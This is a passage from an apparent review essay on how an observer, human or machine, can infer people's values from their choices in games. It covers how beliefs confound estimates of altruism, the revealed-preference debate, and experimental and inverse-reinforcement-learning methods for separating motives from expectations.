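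Knowing the material payoffs narrows the possibilities but still leaves a wide range. Suppose an observer knows that someone playing a one-shot game cares only about litres of water, their own and the other person's, and wants to find out the weight λ. If p is the chance this person gives to the partner cooperating, then cooperating costs them 1 + p litres on average, as it did for the reciprocator in Rabin's model. It brings the partner 3p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − p. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if

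λ ≥ (1 + p)/(4 − p).

Now suppose the person plays many such games with different strangers and cooperates in exactly half of them. Under the noisy-choice rule, this means that the two moves are equally attractive to them. Any of these combinations would explain it:

| Belief that the partner will cooperate | Altruism weight λ |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.43 |
| 75% | 0.54 |
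| 100% | 0.67 |

The person in the bottom row cares more than two and a half times as much about strangers as the person in the top row, yet their records are the same. To choose between the rows, the observer has to find out or assume what the person expects.

### Manski's six proposers

Experimental economists have run into this problem in the ultimatum game, where a refused offer leaves both players with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and many researchers took this as evidence that people like fairness. In *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games*, Manski (2002) pointed out that a proposer who wants only money might make the same offer. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) gives an example with six types of proposer, which is easiest to follow if the sum being divided is $12.

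Some of these proposers want as much money for themselves as possible. The others have a strong preference for fairness, and value an outcome at the proposer's payoff multiplied by the responder's. Within each group, proposers hold one of three beliefs about the responder:

- Optimists think that even an offer of nothing has a 50% chance of acceptance, and that the chance rises steadily to 100% at $6.
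- Moderates think that the chance rises from zero for an offer of nothing to 100% at $6.
- Pessimists think that it rises steadily from zero and reaches 100% only at $12.

A pessimist who wants only money, for example, expects a $3 offer to succeed a quarter of the time, which would leave an average of $2.25. A $6 offer succeeds half the time and leaves an average of $3, the most this proposer can expect. The same reasoning gives the best offer for every type:

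| Belief | Wants only money | Wants fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | $3 | $6 |
| Moderate | $6 | $6 |
| Pessimist | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, including two that have no interest in fairness. The proposer who offers $8 wants the same thing as the other fair-minded proposers and is only more pessimistic about the responder, so it would be a mistake to read the offer as exceptional generosity. Moderates make the same offer whichever motive they have, so even an observer who knew a moderate's beliefs precisely could not infer the motive from the offer.

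Economists have usually dealt with the problem by assuming rational expectations. In the ultimatum game, this means assuming that proposers know how often responders accept each offer. Manski finds the assumption implausible in most settings, because people trying to learn such facts from limited experience face the same difficulties as the economists who study them. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* makes a related criticism. If an experimenter wants to learn how common different types of people are, assuming rational expectations means assuming that the subjects already know.

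Evidence on beliefs in repeated games supports these doubts. In Aoyagi and colleagues' open-ended game, the subjects who always defected wrongly expected everyone else to do the same. An observer who assumed that these subjects knew how likely others were to cooperate might conclude that they gave up the rewards of cooperation because they disliked cooperating or wanted to hurt their partners.

A wrong assumption about beliefs can have the same effect even when a choice does not involve other people's reactions. Manski shows this with students deciding how long to stay in education. If students ignore their own ability when they estimate what they would earn with more schooling, an economist who assumes they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they do not care about earnings.

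Choices are still informative. In *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, Castillo, Cross and Freer had 83 people play many ultimatum games with different sums of money and different costs of giving. They assumed that people like changes that benefit everybody, provided their own gain is at least as large as anyone else's, and that proposers know this about responders. These assumptions rule out some patterns of offers, but 69 of the 83 proposers showed none of those patterns, so their choices fit some combination of preferences and beliefs that satisfies the assumptions. But both selfish preferences and the standard models of fairness satisfy them, so this result does not show which kind of preferences a proposer has.

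### Threats that nobody carries out

In a repeated game, the beliefs that matter most concern things that may never happen. The selfish neighbour shows restraint because they expect the partner to punish a defection. If this threat deters the neighbour, the partner never has to carry it out.

A strategy covers far more situations than any one record can. A complete plan for five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma must give a move for 341 histories: one at the start, 4 after the first round, 16 after the second, 64 after the third and 256 after the fourth. Two people who cooperate throughout reach only five of these. Their records are identical whether they follow always cooperate, tit-for-tat or grim trigger, because these strategies differ only in histories the pair never reach. All three give the observed moves the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged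 however long the pair keep cooperating.

This gap in the record makes it hard to work out what the neighbour values. Suppose the continuation probability is 0.6 and both neighbours have always cooperated. The table shows how much the first neighbour must care about the second for cooperation to be worthwhile, depending on what the first expects to happen after a defection.

| Expected response to a defection | Cooperating is worthwhile if | Lowest λ |
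|---|---|---|
| Partner never cooperates again (grim trigger) | 7.5 + 7.5λ ≥ 6.5 + 1.5λ | −0.17 |
| Partner defects once, if the neighbour then cooperates (tit-for-tat) | 4.8 + 4.8λ ≥ 5 + 3λ | 0.11 |
| Partner carries on cooperating (always cooperate) | 3 + 3λ ≥ 5 | 0.67 |

The top row compares expected totals for the whole relationship. The middle row covers the day of the defection and the day after, and the bottom row covers a single day. In each row, the terms with λ count the partner's water.

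A neighbour who expects the harshest response to defection would cooperate even if they slightly wished to harm their partner, because the partner's cooperation is worth so much. If they expect no response, they would cooperate only if they were strongly altruistic. Years of peaceful sharing therefore fit both explanations and everything between them.

Even after so long together, neither neighbour has more evidence than the observer about how the other would react, because neither has ever tested it. An occasional accident, such as a broken gauge that leads one neighbour to take too much, would reveal the partner's plan. The observer would then need to know whether the partner saw it as an accident.

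A threat that is never made can also hide what someone wants most. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) uses an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, with characters from *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and if he does, she accepts or refuses.

| | Darcy's payoff | Elizabeth's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Darcy does not propose | 2 | 2 |
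| Darcy proposes and Elizabeth accepts | 3 | 1 |
| Darcy proposes and Elizabeth refuses | 1 | 3 |

Darcy would most like to marry Elizabeth, but she would refuse him, and if he knows this, he doesn't propose. Observers see only that he doesn't propose, and could easily conclude that he doesn't want to marry her. No experiment could offer Darcy a direct choice between being accepted and being refused, because that choice is Elizabeth's.

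### Are preferences anything more than patterns of choice?

Some economists have tried to avoid the problem by doing without hidden motives. In 1938, Paul Samuelson tried to derive the theory of consumer demand from observable choices alone, an approach that became known as revealed preference. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) distinguishes three current meanings of the term. It can be a set of tools for predicting new choices from old ones, a rule that economists should use no evidence except choices, or a claim that preferences are nothing but patterns in choices. The last is the most controversial. If it were true, a neighbour who always shared the water would by definition prefer sharing, and there would be no further fact about their motives to discover.

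Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, argued that people may act as if they had preferences they lack. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two selfish players both end up with more if they follow a custom of acting as if they would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. Their choices then match those of considerate people, but they remain selfish and follow the custom for what it brings them.

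Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon revealed preference, and that attempts to apply it to games show this especially clearly. Choices reveal preferences only if we already know the person's beliefs. Beck illustrates the point with Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes wasabi would be wrong about what Sam will order next. *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* argues that choices would not reveal preferences even if we could take beliefs as given.

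The game theorist Ken Binmore is the best-known defender of revealed preference in games. To write down Adam's payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma with Eve, Binmore asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve would cooperate, and what he would do if he knew that she would defect. If Adam would defect in both cases, the theorist gives defection the higher payoff in both. On this view, defection has the higher payoff because Adam would choose it, so the payoff does not explain why he defects.

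Binmore asks what Adam would choose if he knew Eve's move in advance, which removes Adam's uncertainty. Lehtinen replies that this changes the game, because the real Adam has to choose between two gambles on what Eve will do and never gets to pick freely among all the outcomes. Observers also see only the outcomes that the players reach, so they learn little about how the players rank the rest. Lehtinen accepts that payoffs can be thought of as describing what people *would* choose if someone offered them the outcomes directly. But hypothetical choices are no more observable than preferences, so this doesn't give the observer a way to find out what Adam wants.

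Lehtinen's argument is the stronger one for value learning. Even if Binmore is right about what payoffs mean, the observer at the well does not have the answers to Binmore's questions, because neither neighbour has ever chosen while knowing for certain what the other would do and having no later days to worry about.

Binmore also concedes that more than one motive can explain the same choice. About half of inexperienced subjects cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They may care about the other player, or they may be unconsciously following a social norm that suits repeated interactions. Binmore says both explanations fit the data equally well, but he favours the norm because people change their behaviour as they gain experience. A model that explains a beginner's choices by concern for others will therefore mispredict what the same person does later. The argument is reasonable, but,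 as Lehtinen notes, the norm is as much a psychological hypothesis as the concern for others.

Sen describes people who will take an apple from a bowl that holds two, but not from a bowl that holds only one. They seem to prefer an apple to nothing and also nothing to an apple. Binmore answers that the theorist has described the options badly, because taking the last apple also breaks a rule of etiquette. Lehtinen agrees that the new description removes the contradiction, but points out that nobody could arrive at it without already knowing the etiquette.

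Often a person's choices contain no contradiction to alert the observer. In another of Lehtinen's examples, a guest who hates milk drinks two glasses because the hosts would take a refusal as an insult. On the next visit the guest can manage only one. If we record only whether the guest drank milk, the two choices are consistent, but the guest would always refuse milk at home. Similarly, a neighbour who shares water to avoid a bad reputation may do so consistently, then stop after moving away.

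Philosophers including Johanna Thoma, Christopher Clarke and Kate Vredenburgh have offered new defences of revealed preference theory. Thoma argues, among other things, that it lets economists avoid taking sides on how the mind works, and that it applies to any agent whose choices form a consistent pattern, whatever process produces them. Beck replies that economists can have these advantages and treat preferences as mental states, by defining a preference by its role in turning beliefs and circumstances into choices and leaving open what carries out that role in the brain. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, also defend treating preferences as real, and compare them to electrons, which physicists cannot observe directly either.

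The revival does little to help a machine learn values, even if its defenders are right. As Beck describes it, their claim covers only what the word "preference" means in economic models. An economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that they prefer red wine and be describing their own state of mind. When a neighbour breaks a leg, the machine has to infer whether the other neighbour prefers to help in this everyday sense.

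### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

A machine can face ambiguity even when it observes only one person. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, the woman who walks past the cloudy spring to fetch clear water would still prefer the clear one if we added 10 to the value of both. Other ambiguity matters, but the right observations can remove it. If she always goes to the far spring, clear water may be worth slightly more or much more to her than the extra fifteen minutes. The observer could learn which by watching what she does when a fallen tree makes the path longer.

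Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a kind that is harder to resolve. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function and a "planner", which turns the person's wants into behaviour and includes all their biases, mistakes and false beliefs. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. Even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function will fit that behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. The table gives four explanations for the woman's walks to the far spring.

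| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Clear water | Chooses sensibly |
| Cloudy water from close to home | Always does the opposite of what would suit her |
| To do exactly what she does, whatever that is | Chooses perfectly |
| Nothing in particular | Would behave this way whatever she wanted |

When many explanations fit, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle does not favour the first row, though most people would expect it to. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something.

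Their reasoning starts from the fact that any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The last two rows come very close to this minimum. Each consists of such a description and a few extra lines of code, which add "and she wants to do this" in one row and "and she would do this regardless" in the other. A realistic explanation has to contain more, because separating the person's aims from their errors requires specifying where they go wrong and by how much.

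The second row shows a different problem. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner turns any explanation into its opposite. The two signs cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program is barely longer. The observer therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

The results about the strange explanations are mathematical, but they assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which any chosen explanation was short. The claim that the realistic explanation is much more complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that biases are complicated and that people disagree about what counts as rational. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The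 argument about opposites does not depend on the conjecture, because even if the realistic explanation were the simplest of all, its opposite would be almost as simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that learning values is hopeless. People often agree about what someone wants or whether they have made a mistake, so they must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. A machine would need some of these assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, and argue that no amount of observation could supply them.

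### What other people add to the problem

Assuming that people are more or less rational would rule out the woman who always does the opposite of what would suit her, but it would do little to separate the competing explanations at the well, which already involve rational people. A mildly spiteful neighbour who fears permanent retaliation and a strong altruist who fears nothing are both choosing sensibly, given what they believe.

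The observer could go further and assume that people's beliefs are correct. This makes some sense for the woman at the springs, because the observer can measure the chance that the path will flood and suppose that she knows it from experience. But the observer cannot learn what the neighbours ought to expect of each other by measuring the well, since they would be right whether both expected restraint or both expected theft. How the partner would respond to a defection is a fact about the partner, but neither the neighbour nor the observer has seen that response.

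New surroundings are also less informative when other people are in them. The fallen tree helped because it changed the length of the walk without changing the woman's beliefs about the water. Suppose a drought makes every litre at the shared well more valuable, and the first neighbour starts taking more than a fair share. The neighbour may want the extra water more than to be considerate. Or they may expect the other neighbour to take more because of the drought, and see no point in holding back alone. The drought has changed both the payoffs and the neighbour's beliefs, and the observer sees only the combined effect.

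In Gill and Rosokha's laboratory experiment, students opened with cooperation more often when it paid better, but those in the higher-paying version also expected more cooperation from others before they had played anyone. An observer who attributed the whole increase to the extra points would overestimate how strongly the students responded to money.

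## Which methods can separate values from expectations, and how well do they work?

An ordinary record of choices is not enough by itself to show both what people value and what they expect. Some researchers collect more evidence by asking people what they expect, changing a game so that only expectations change, or watching the same people with different partners. Others interpret the ordinary record with a richer model. Each method's results are only as good as its assumptions about the people it studies.

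### Asking people what they expect

The person who cooperated in half of their games with strangers could have an altruism weight λ anywhere from 0.25 to 0.67. If this person says that about half of strangers cooperate, the estimate narrows to 0.43. Even an inexact answer is useful. If the person actually expects 75% of strangers to cooperate, the correct weight is 0.54, so an error of 25 percentage points in the belief changes the estimate by only about 0.1.

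Evidence from Aoyagi and colleagues suggests that researchers can't reliably infer people's beliefs from their past experience instead of asking about them. In more than three-quarters of cases, subjects' forecasts for the first round differed by over 10 percentage points from the rate of cooperation they had encountered so far, and in 58% of cases by over 20. More than a third of subjects also went through a sequence of moves in their last match that they had never seen before, so they had no direct experience of what would come next.

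In a long relationship, the observer has to ask each person what their partner would do if they defected. Asking what the partner will do tomorrow is not enough, because two neighbours who have always cooperated will both say that the other is almost certain to cooperate, whether they expect permanent retaliation for a defection or none at all. Experimenters usually pay for accurate forecasts, but they cannot check a forecast about something that never happens. Gill and Rosokha solved this by having students choose complete strategies, which specified what each student would do even in situations that no pair reached. People outside a laboratory don't write down complete strategies, so the observer has to trust their answers.

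Asking people about their beliefs can also change what they do. *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data* (Aguirregabiria and Xie, 2016) cites an experiment by Rutström and Wilcox in which asking for beliefs before a game seriously affected how people played it. In repeated public goods games, paying for accurate forecasts improves the forecasts but also tends to raise contributions. Aoyagi and colleagues waited four matches before mentioning beliefs and saw no such effect on cooperation. A machine that keeps asking two neighbours whether they trust each other might lead them to doubt each other.

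Other experiments have found that the beliefs people state differ from those that researchers infer from their actions. The stated beliefs may still be correct, because inferring a belief from an action requires researchers to assume what the person wants, and that assumption could be wrong.

Asking people what they expect can leave their motives unclear, even when they answer accurately. Manski's moderate proposers, for example, offer half regardless of motive. Asking works best when people with different values would act differently even if they held the same belief.

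### Changing only the other player's payoffs

Aguirregabiria and Xie try to learn about players' beliefs without asking players to report them. The same kinds of people play several versions of a game in which only one player's payoffs change. The other player has no new reason to prefer one outcome to another, but does have a reason to expect the opponent to behave differently. If the player with fixed payoffs makes different choices, the cause should be a change in beliefs.

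The idea has been applied to an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt with 50 students, half in each of two roles. Both players pick A or B at the same time. The first player wins if the picks match, and the second wins if they differ. The second player always gets 80 cents for winning and 40 for losing. The experimenters changed only the first player's prize when both pick A, raising it to 320 cents in one version and cutting it to 44 in another.

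| First player's prize for matching on A | First player picks A | Second player picks B | Log odds of the second player picking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 48% | 52% | 0.08 |
| 320 cents | 96% | 84% | 1.66 |
| 44 cents | 8% | 20% | −1.39 |

The last column makes the method easier to follow. Under the noisy-choice rule, the logarithm of the odds of a choice rises in a straight line with its expected advantage, which in turn depends in a straight line on the player's belief:

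log odds of picking B = a + b × (believed chance that the first player picks A)

Here a and b depend only on the second player's own payoffs, so they are the same in all three versions. The log odds went up by 1.58 when the prize rose and down by 1.47 when it fell. Dividing one change by the other cancels the unknown b, so second players' beliefs must have moved about 0.93 times as far when the prize fell as when it rose, whatever these players thought 80 cents was worth.

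The first players' actual choices moved by 40 percentage points in one direction and 48 in the other, a ratio of 0.83, which is close to 0.93. Aguirregabiria and Xie found no sign in formal tests that the second players' beliefs were wrong, but with only 25 people in each role, the tests could easily miss a moderate error.

This procedure gives the relative size of the changes in belief, but not the beliefs themselves. Beliefs that changed half as much would lead to the same choices if players reacted to them twice as strongly. To work out the beliefs, the researcher generally needs two more pieces of information, for example that beliefs were correct in two of the versions, or that people's stated beliefs in those versions can be trusted. One is enough in this game because the second player's payoffs are symmetrical. The researcher must also know how noise enters people's choices, or run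 a more elaborate experiment to find out.

These methods don't work for the first players, because their own payoffs changed. The 96% who picked A for a prize of 320 cents may have misjudged their opponents, or they may have wanted the money enough to accept a poor chance of getting it.

A second experiment, by Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels, showed clearer errors in participants' beliefs. Each member of a group chose between a safe payment and a risky option, which paid €15 if enough of the others also chose it and nothing otherwise. The experimenters varied how many others were needed, which changed the chance of success but not the payments. The table gives Aguirregabiria and Xie's estimates for groups of seven when the safe payment was €3.

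| Share of the others who had to join in | Estimated belief that enough would | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27% | 7% |
| Two-thirds | 36% | 77% |
| One-third | 56% | Over 99% |

People overestimated their chance of success when success was hard and underestimated it when success was easy. An observer who assumed their beliefs were correct would have had to attribute their caution in the easy game to a strong dislike of risk. The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern, because they depend on the assumption that beliefs were correct in certain versions of the game. Aguirregabiria and Xie chose those versions partly by testing the same data. At the largest safe payment, €13.5, the estimates imply that people valued a larger sum less than a smaller one, which they take as a sign that the assumption failed there.

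The method requires people to care only about their own money, which is a more basic problem for an observer interested in altruism. Suppose a second player in the matching game is sure that the first will pick A for the 320-cent prize. Picking B gives the second player 80 cents and the first 40, while picking A gives the second player 40 and the first 320. A second player with an altruism weight λ above one-seventh would prefer A (40 + 320λ > 80 + 40λ). Raising the first player's prize then changes what the second player wants as well as what they expect. The group game has the same weakness, since joining in can help the others reach their target.

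A more careful change to the payoffs would avoid part of this problem. Suppose two strangers play the neighbours' game once, and the village promises the second an extra litre for showing restraint, whatever the first does. The first stranger's move doesn't affect whether the second gets that litre, so even an altruist would have no reason to weigh that extra gain when choosing a move. If the first stranger's behaviour changes, it is probably because they now expect something different from the second.

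The direction of the change would also help distinguish reciprocators from selfish people and altruists. A cooperator in this game gives up 1 + p litres and brings the partner 4 − p. As p rises, the cooperator gives up more and the partner gains less, so a selfish person or an altruist with a fixed weight would cooperate slightly less often. A Rabin-style reciprocator with a weight on kindness above 1 would cooperate more. The test is imperfect because someone who dislikes unequal outcomes might react to the bonus itself. In a repeated game, an altruist might also cooperate today to keep the partner cooperating and earning the bonus.

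### Observing the same people in different groups

Villin and Dimitrakakis set out to recover altruism itself, along with what each person wants for themselves. In their model, a person's total reward is

total reward = own reward + λ × average reward of the others in the group.

Each person's own reward depends on the situation and their action. Each person has one altruism weight, which stays the same whoever they are with.

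A small example shows why a change of company helps. Anna shares a well with Ben on some days and with Cara on others. Leaving some water behind costs her an unknown amount c. It is worth 4 to Ben, whose garden is dry, and 1 to Cara. Anna leaves water on 73% of her days with Ben, which under the noisy-choice rule with β = 1 means that leaving it is better for her by 1. From this alone, c could be 3 with λ = 1, or 1 with λ = 0.5, or 0 with λ = 0.25. But she leaves water on only 12% of her days with Cara, so there it is worse for her by 2. The two equations

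−c + 4λ = 1 and −c + λ = −2

have only one solution, λ = 1 and c = 3.

In this example the observer already knew what the water was worth to Ben and Cara. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can work out everyone's rewards and altruism together if each person appears in two groups where the others behave differently enough. The observer can then determine the altruism weights exactly, and each person's own rewards up to a constant that doesn't affect their choices. Three people who take turns in pairs are enough, because each appears in two of the three pairs. With a single group, even an observer who knew the altruism weights could not fully recover the rewards, because adding to a reward at one moment and subtracting from it later can leave behaviour unchanged. The proof assumes that the observer knows how people behave in every situation, and Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge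 that checking whether two groups differ enough is hard in practice.

They also assume that people are in a quantal response equilibrium, where everyone follows the noisy-choice rule and is right about how the others behave. This assumption removes the problem of unknown beliefs, because the observer can infer each person's beliefs from the others' behaviour. Noisy choice also helps with threats that nobody carries out, because people will sometimes defect by accident. If the record of the situation includes recent moves, the observer will eventually see how a partner reacts, though real neighbours may go for years without such an accident.

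In some games, the same set of rewards leads to more than one such equilibrium, although Villin and Dimitrakakis say there is only ever one. For example, two friends might each choose between two cafés and get 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. With β = 4, both going to the first café 98% of the time is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second 98% of the time. This matters little for the proof, which starts from observed behaviour, but it matters more for a method that has to predict behaviour from rewards.

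They offer two methods for estimating rewards from limited data, both of which give probabilities to different combinations of rewards and altruism weights:

- The direct method calculates the equilibrium that each combination would produce, then asks how likely the observed actions would be in that equilibrium. This is the one-person method from the springs, extended to a group.
- The policy-first method begins by estimating how each person tends to act in each situation, without asking why. It then favours combinations of rewards under which those tendencies come close to being good responses to one another.

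The policy-first method comes in two versions. One measures how much anyone could gain by switching to their best response. The other is much quicker to compute and measures how far people's behaviour is from a noisy response to the rest of the group. Villin and Dimitrakakis present the method as free of the equilibrium assumption, and it does allow for mistakes, but it still compares behaviour with a good response to what the others *actually* do. Someone who responds sensibly to a false belief would therefore look like someone who makes mistakes or wants something else.

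All of their tests used simulated players. In one set of randomly generated games, each game had three players drawn from a pool of four, with altruism weights from −5 to 5. The table shows the average error in the estimated weights, scaled so that random guessing gives an error of 1.

| Method | Four different groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-first, distance from a noisy response | 0.02 | 0.35 |
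| Policy-first, possible gain from switching | 0.39 | 1.43 |
| Direct | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Every method received the same total amount of data, so the improvement came from variety. Two existing methods, which used a single group, scored 0.86 and 3.31. The direct method did well even with one group, but the simulated players were in exactly the kind of equilibrium it assumes. It was less reliable in games with four players at a time.

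The other test used a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, in which players cook and deliver meals. Three chefs worked in pairs. One cared about cooking, one about delivering and one about both. All had altruism weights between −0.25 and 0, so they were indifferent or slightly hostile to each other. With data from all three pairs, the quicker policy-first method had an error of 0.008 for altruism and 0.016 for the chefs' own rewards. With data from only one pair, the errors were 0.076 and 0.225.

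Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with a machine that used the estimated rewards and a chosen altruism weight. With rewards learned from all three pairs, the machine helped or hindered its partner almost exactly as well as one given the true rewards, although none of the observed chefs was kind. With rewards learned by one of the existing methods, raising the machine's altruism did not benefit the partner and sometimes made the partner worse off, so a machine that gives great weight to another person's welfare can still do harm if its estimate of what that person wants is wrong.

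### Testing the model against reciprocity

The simulations show that the approach works when its assumptions hold, one of which is that people know each other's rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who are familiar with each other, and explain that otherwise people's behaviour would change as they learned. Strangers do not meet this condition. Old neighbours might come close, but even they can be wrong about how much the other would mind a dry garden.

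Errors of this kind can make a selfish person look altruistic. Suppose Anna is entirely selfish, and leaving water lowers her payoff by 3. She expects Ben to return the favour with help worth 4 and Cara to return it with help worth 1. The net benefit to her of leaving water is again 1 with Ben and −2 with Cara, so she behaves as she would with λ = 1. If Ben and Cara do return the favour, a model that tracks their later behaviour can detect this. If they don't, the model can't represent Anna's mistake and may count it as concern for them. Changing who she is with changes both her expectations and the needs of the people around her.

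The assumption that altruism does not depend on the partner causes more serious trouble, because it rules out intrinsic reciprocity. Someone who returns good for good may have a weight of 1 towards a considerate partner and 0 towards an inconsiderate one. If Anna is like this, her two equations become

−c + 4 × λ for Ben = 1 and −c + λ for Cara = −2,

which leaves three unknowns. Adding a third partner would add another equation and another unknown. A model with a single weight might fit her behaviour with a middling value that describes how she treats nobody. It might also conclude that one partner needs water more than the other, when the real difference is how they have treated her.

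It would be more useful to observe Anna with each partner before and after that partner has helped her, because the partner's record of helping her could change while their needs stayed the same. Villin and Dimitrakakis list altruism that depends on past actions as a subject for future work. An observer would also need to separate Anna's gratitude from her expectation of further help, perhaps by watching what she does on her last day at the well.

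### Inferring changes of intention

Hausladen and colleagues study real people and allow for preferences that change during a game. They pooled 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated public goods games of 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds, in which players saw the others' average contribution after each round.

They first clustered people by the pattern of their contributions over time, together with those of the rest of their group. Their measure of similarity stretches or compresses time, so someone who stops contributing in round three can be in the same cluster as someone who stops in round eight. In the ten-round games, this gave six clusters, including steady cooperators and steady free riders.

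They then fitted a form of inverse reinforcement learning to each cluster. This method assumes that a person acts on one of two hidden reward functions, or "intentions", at any time and may switch between rounds. It estimates the two reward functions, the chance of switching and the probability that each intention was active in each round. One intention was broadly cooperative and the other uncooperative.

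The most surprising cluster consists of people who alternate between high and low contributions, whom Hausladen and colleagues call "Switchers". They make up 21.4% of the whole sample. Earlier studies usually put such people in a residual group with a label such as "confused" or "other". The share of Switchers fell with game length, from 41% of players in the 7-round games to 34% in the 10-round games, 10% in the 20-round games and none in the 30-round games.

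It would be hard to tell from the model whether a switch of intention is really a change of belief, because the model includes what the others have contributed but not what the person expects them to contribute next. For example, a reciprocator with k = 6 in the neighbours' game cooperates only if at least 80% sure that the partner will. If this person's confidence goes from 82% to 78% and back to 82%, they cooperate, defect and cooperate again. Their values have not changed, but a model that explains sudden changes in behaviour by a new reward function would produce two changes of intention.

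Hausladen and colleagues suggest that Switchers may be uncertain about strategy at first and settle on one with experience, which would explain why longer games have fewer of them. But Switchers' contributions were only weakly related to those of their group, with a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.41 for everyone else. This counts against a simple version of the explanation, because the relationship should be stronger if Switchers were revising their beliefs in response to what the others did. Their beliefs may still have changed for reasons that the others' contributions do not capture.

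Switchers may also be choosing at random. Someone who flipped a coin every round would change direction about half the time, and their choices would be unrelated to their own previous move or to anyone else's. Switchers come close to this, changing direction an estimated 39% to 48% of the time. Hausladen and colleagues interpret the pattern as active experimentation with strategies, but the same numbers could come from people who didn't understand the game or weren't paying attention. The clusters also overlap, since 27% of people in the ten-round games were closer to another cluster than to their own.

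In other clusters, players who seem to change their intentions may be following a single plan all along. One cluster contributed almost everything until some point in the game and then almost nothing, as a player using grim trigger would once others disappointed them. Another cooperated early and stopped towards the end. Hausladen and colleagues compare these people to the farsighted free riders in earlier research, who "feed the cow" by contributing at first and then "milk" it. Such a person wants money throughout the game, so calling them cooperative and then uncooperative describes their moves accurately but not their values.

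Experimenters could test these explanations by having players in the same game forecast the others' contributions every round. If the forecasts jump just before the players switch, beliefs are the likely cause. Experimenters could also use the strategy method before and after the game. A player whose contribution plan stays the same has probably kept the same values. Hausladen and colleagues acknowledge that different motives may produce similar paths, and their data contain no forecasts that could separate those motives.

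### Learning altruism from an online game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, carried out the whole process of value learning, from observing people to inferring a reward function and having a machine act on it in new situations. They argue that AI systems should learn the values of the community they work in, much as a child does. To test the idea, they recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had led them to expect more altruism from the Latino participants.

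Participants played a version of Overcooked in which two cooks in adjoining kitchens each made onion soup for their own score. The cook on the left had onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right had to walk much further for them. The left cook could help by putting an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this took time from their own cooking. Each participant played three 60-second rounds, on the left in the first and third and on the right in the second. Participants did not know that the other cook was a computer program. When the program played on the right, it called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

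In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. Individuals varied so much that the two groups overlapped heavily (the standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21). The groups also differed in other ways, including gender (78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants), so ethnic background may not be the only reason for the difference in sharing.

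Oliveira and colleagues trained the machine on only the first round. They took 2,958 short sequences, each running from when a participant picked up an onion to when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. In about 16% of the sequences, the onion went on the bridge. They described each moment of play with 18 numbers, such as the cook's position and whether the other cook had an onion, and a neural network converted these numbers into a reward. Training repeatedly adjusted the network until a machine pursuing that reward moved through the kitchen much as the participants had.

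The learned rewards matched the difference in sharing between the groups. On a scale where onions in one's own pot counted as 1, the other cook having an onion counted as 0.27 in the reward learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the reward learned from White participants. The first value is more than three times the second, but the groups' sharing differed by a factor of less than two, so these values are safer to treat as a ranking than as measured altruism weights.

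The researchers tested the learned rewards in six new kitchen layouts, some of which made helping quicker and others slower. Without further training, the reward learned from Latino participants favoured sharing more than the other reward did in all six layouts. This is evidence that the machine had learned more than a fixed series of movements.

A second test used a game less like the original. At each step, a machine with a fairly good income decided whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. The researchers adapted the reward functions by hand, replacing "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource" and doing the same for the machine's own onions. The machine with a weight of 0.27 on the other agent donated more often than the one with 0.08, which is not surprising, since that weight was what distinguished their rewards. The result shows that a reward function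 can carry over to a new task once somebody has matched up its parts. To find out whether people's altruism also carries over, researchers would need to have Latino and White participants play the donation game too, as Oliveira and colleagues suggest.

The study's design gives little basis for separating altruism from expected return. None of the 18 numbers represents what a participant expected from the other cook. Suppose a selfish participant thought there was a 27% chance that giving an onion now would lead to getting one back later. Passing an onion would be worth 0.27 to this person, the same as to someone who wanted nothing in return and gave the other cook's onion a weight of 0.27. The Latino participants may therefore have cared more about the other cook or expected more help in return.

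Sharing in the first round could not earn anyone help in the second, because the researchers assigned help at random. Participants did not know this and thought they were dealing with a person, so they could have shared in the hope of a return. An observer who assumed that participants' beliefs were correct would wrongly rule out this motive.

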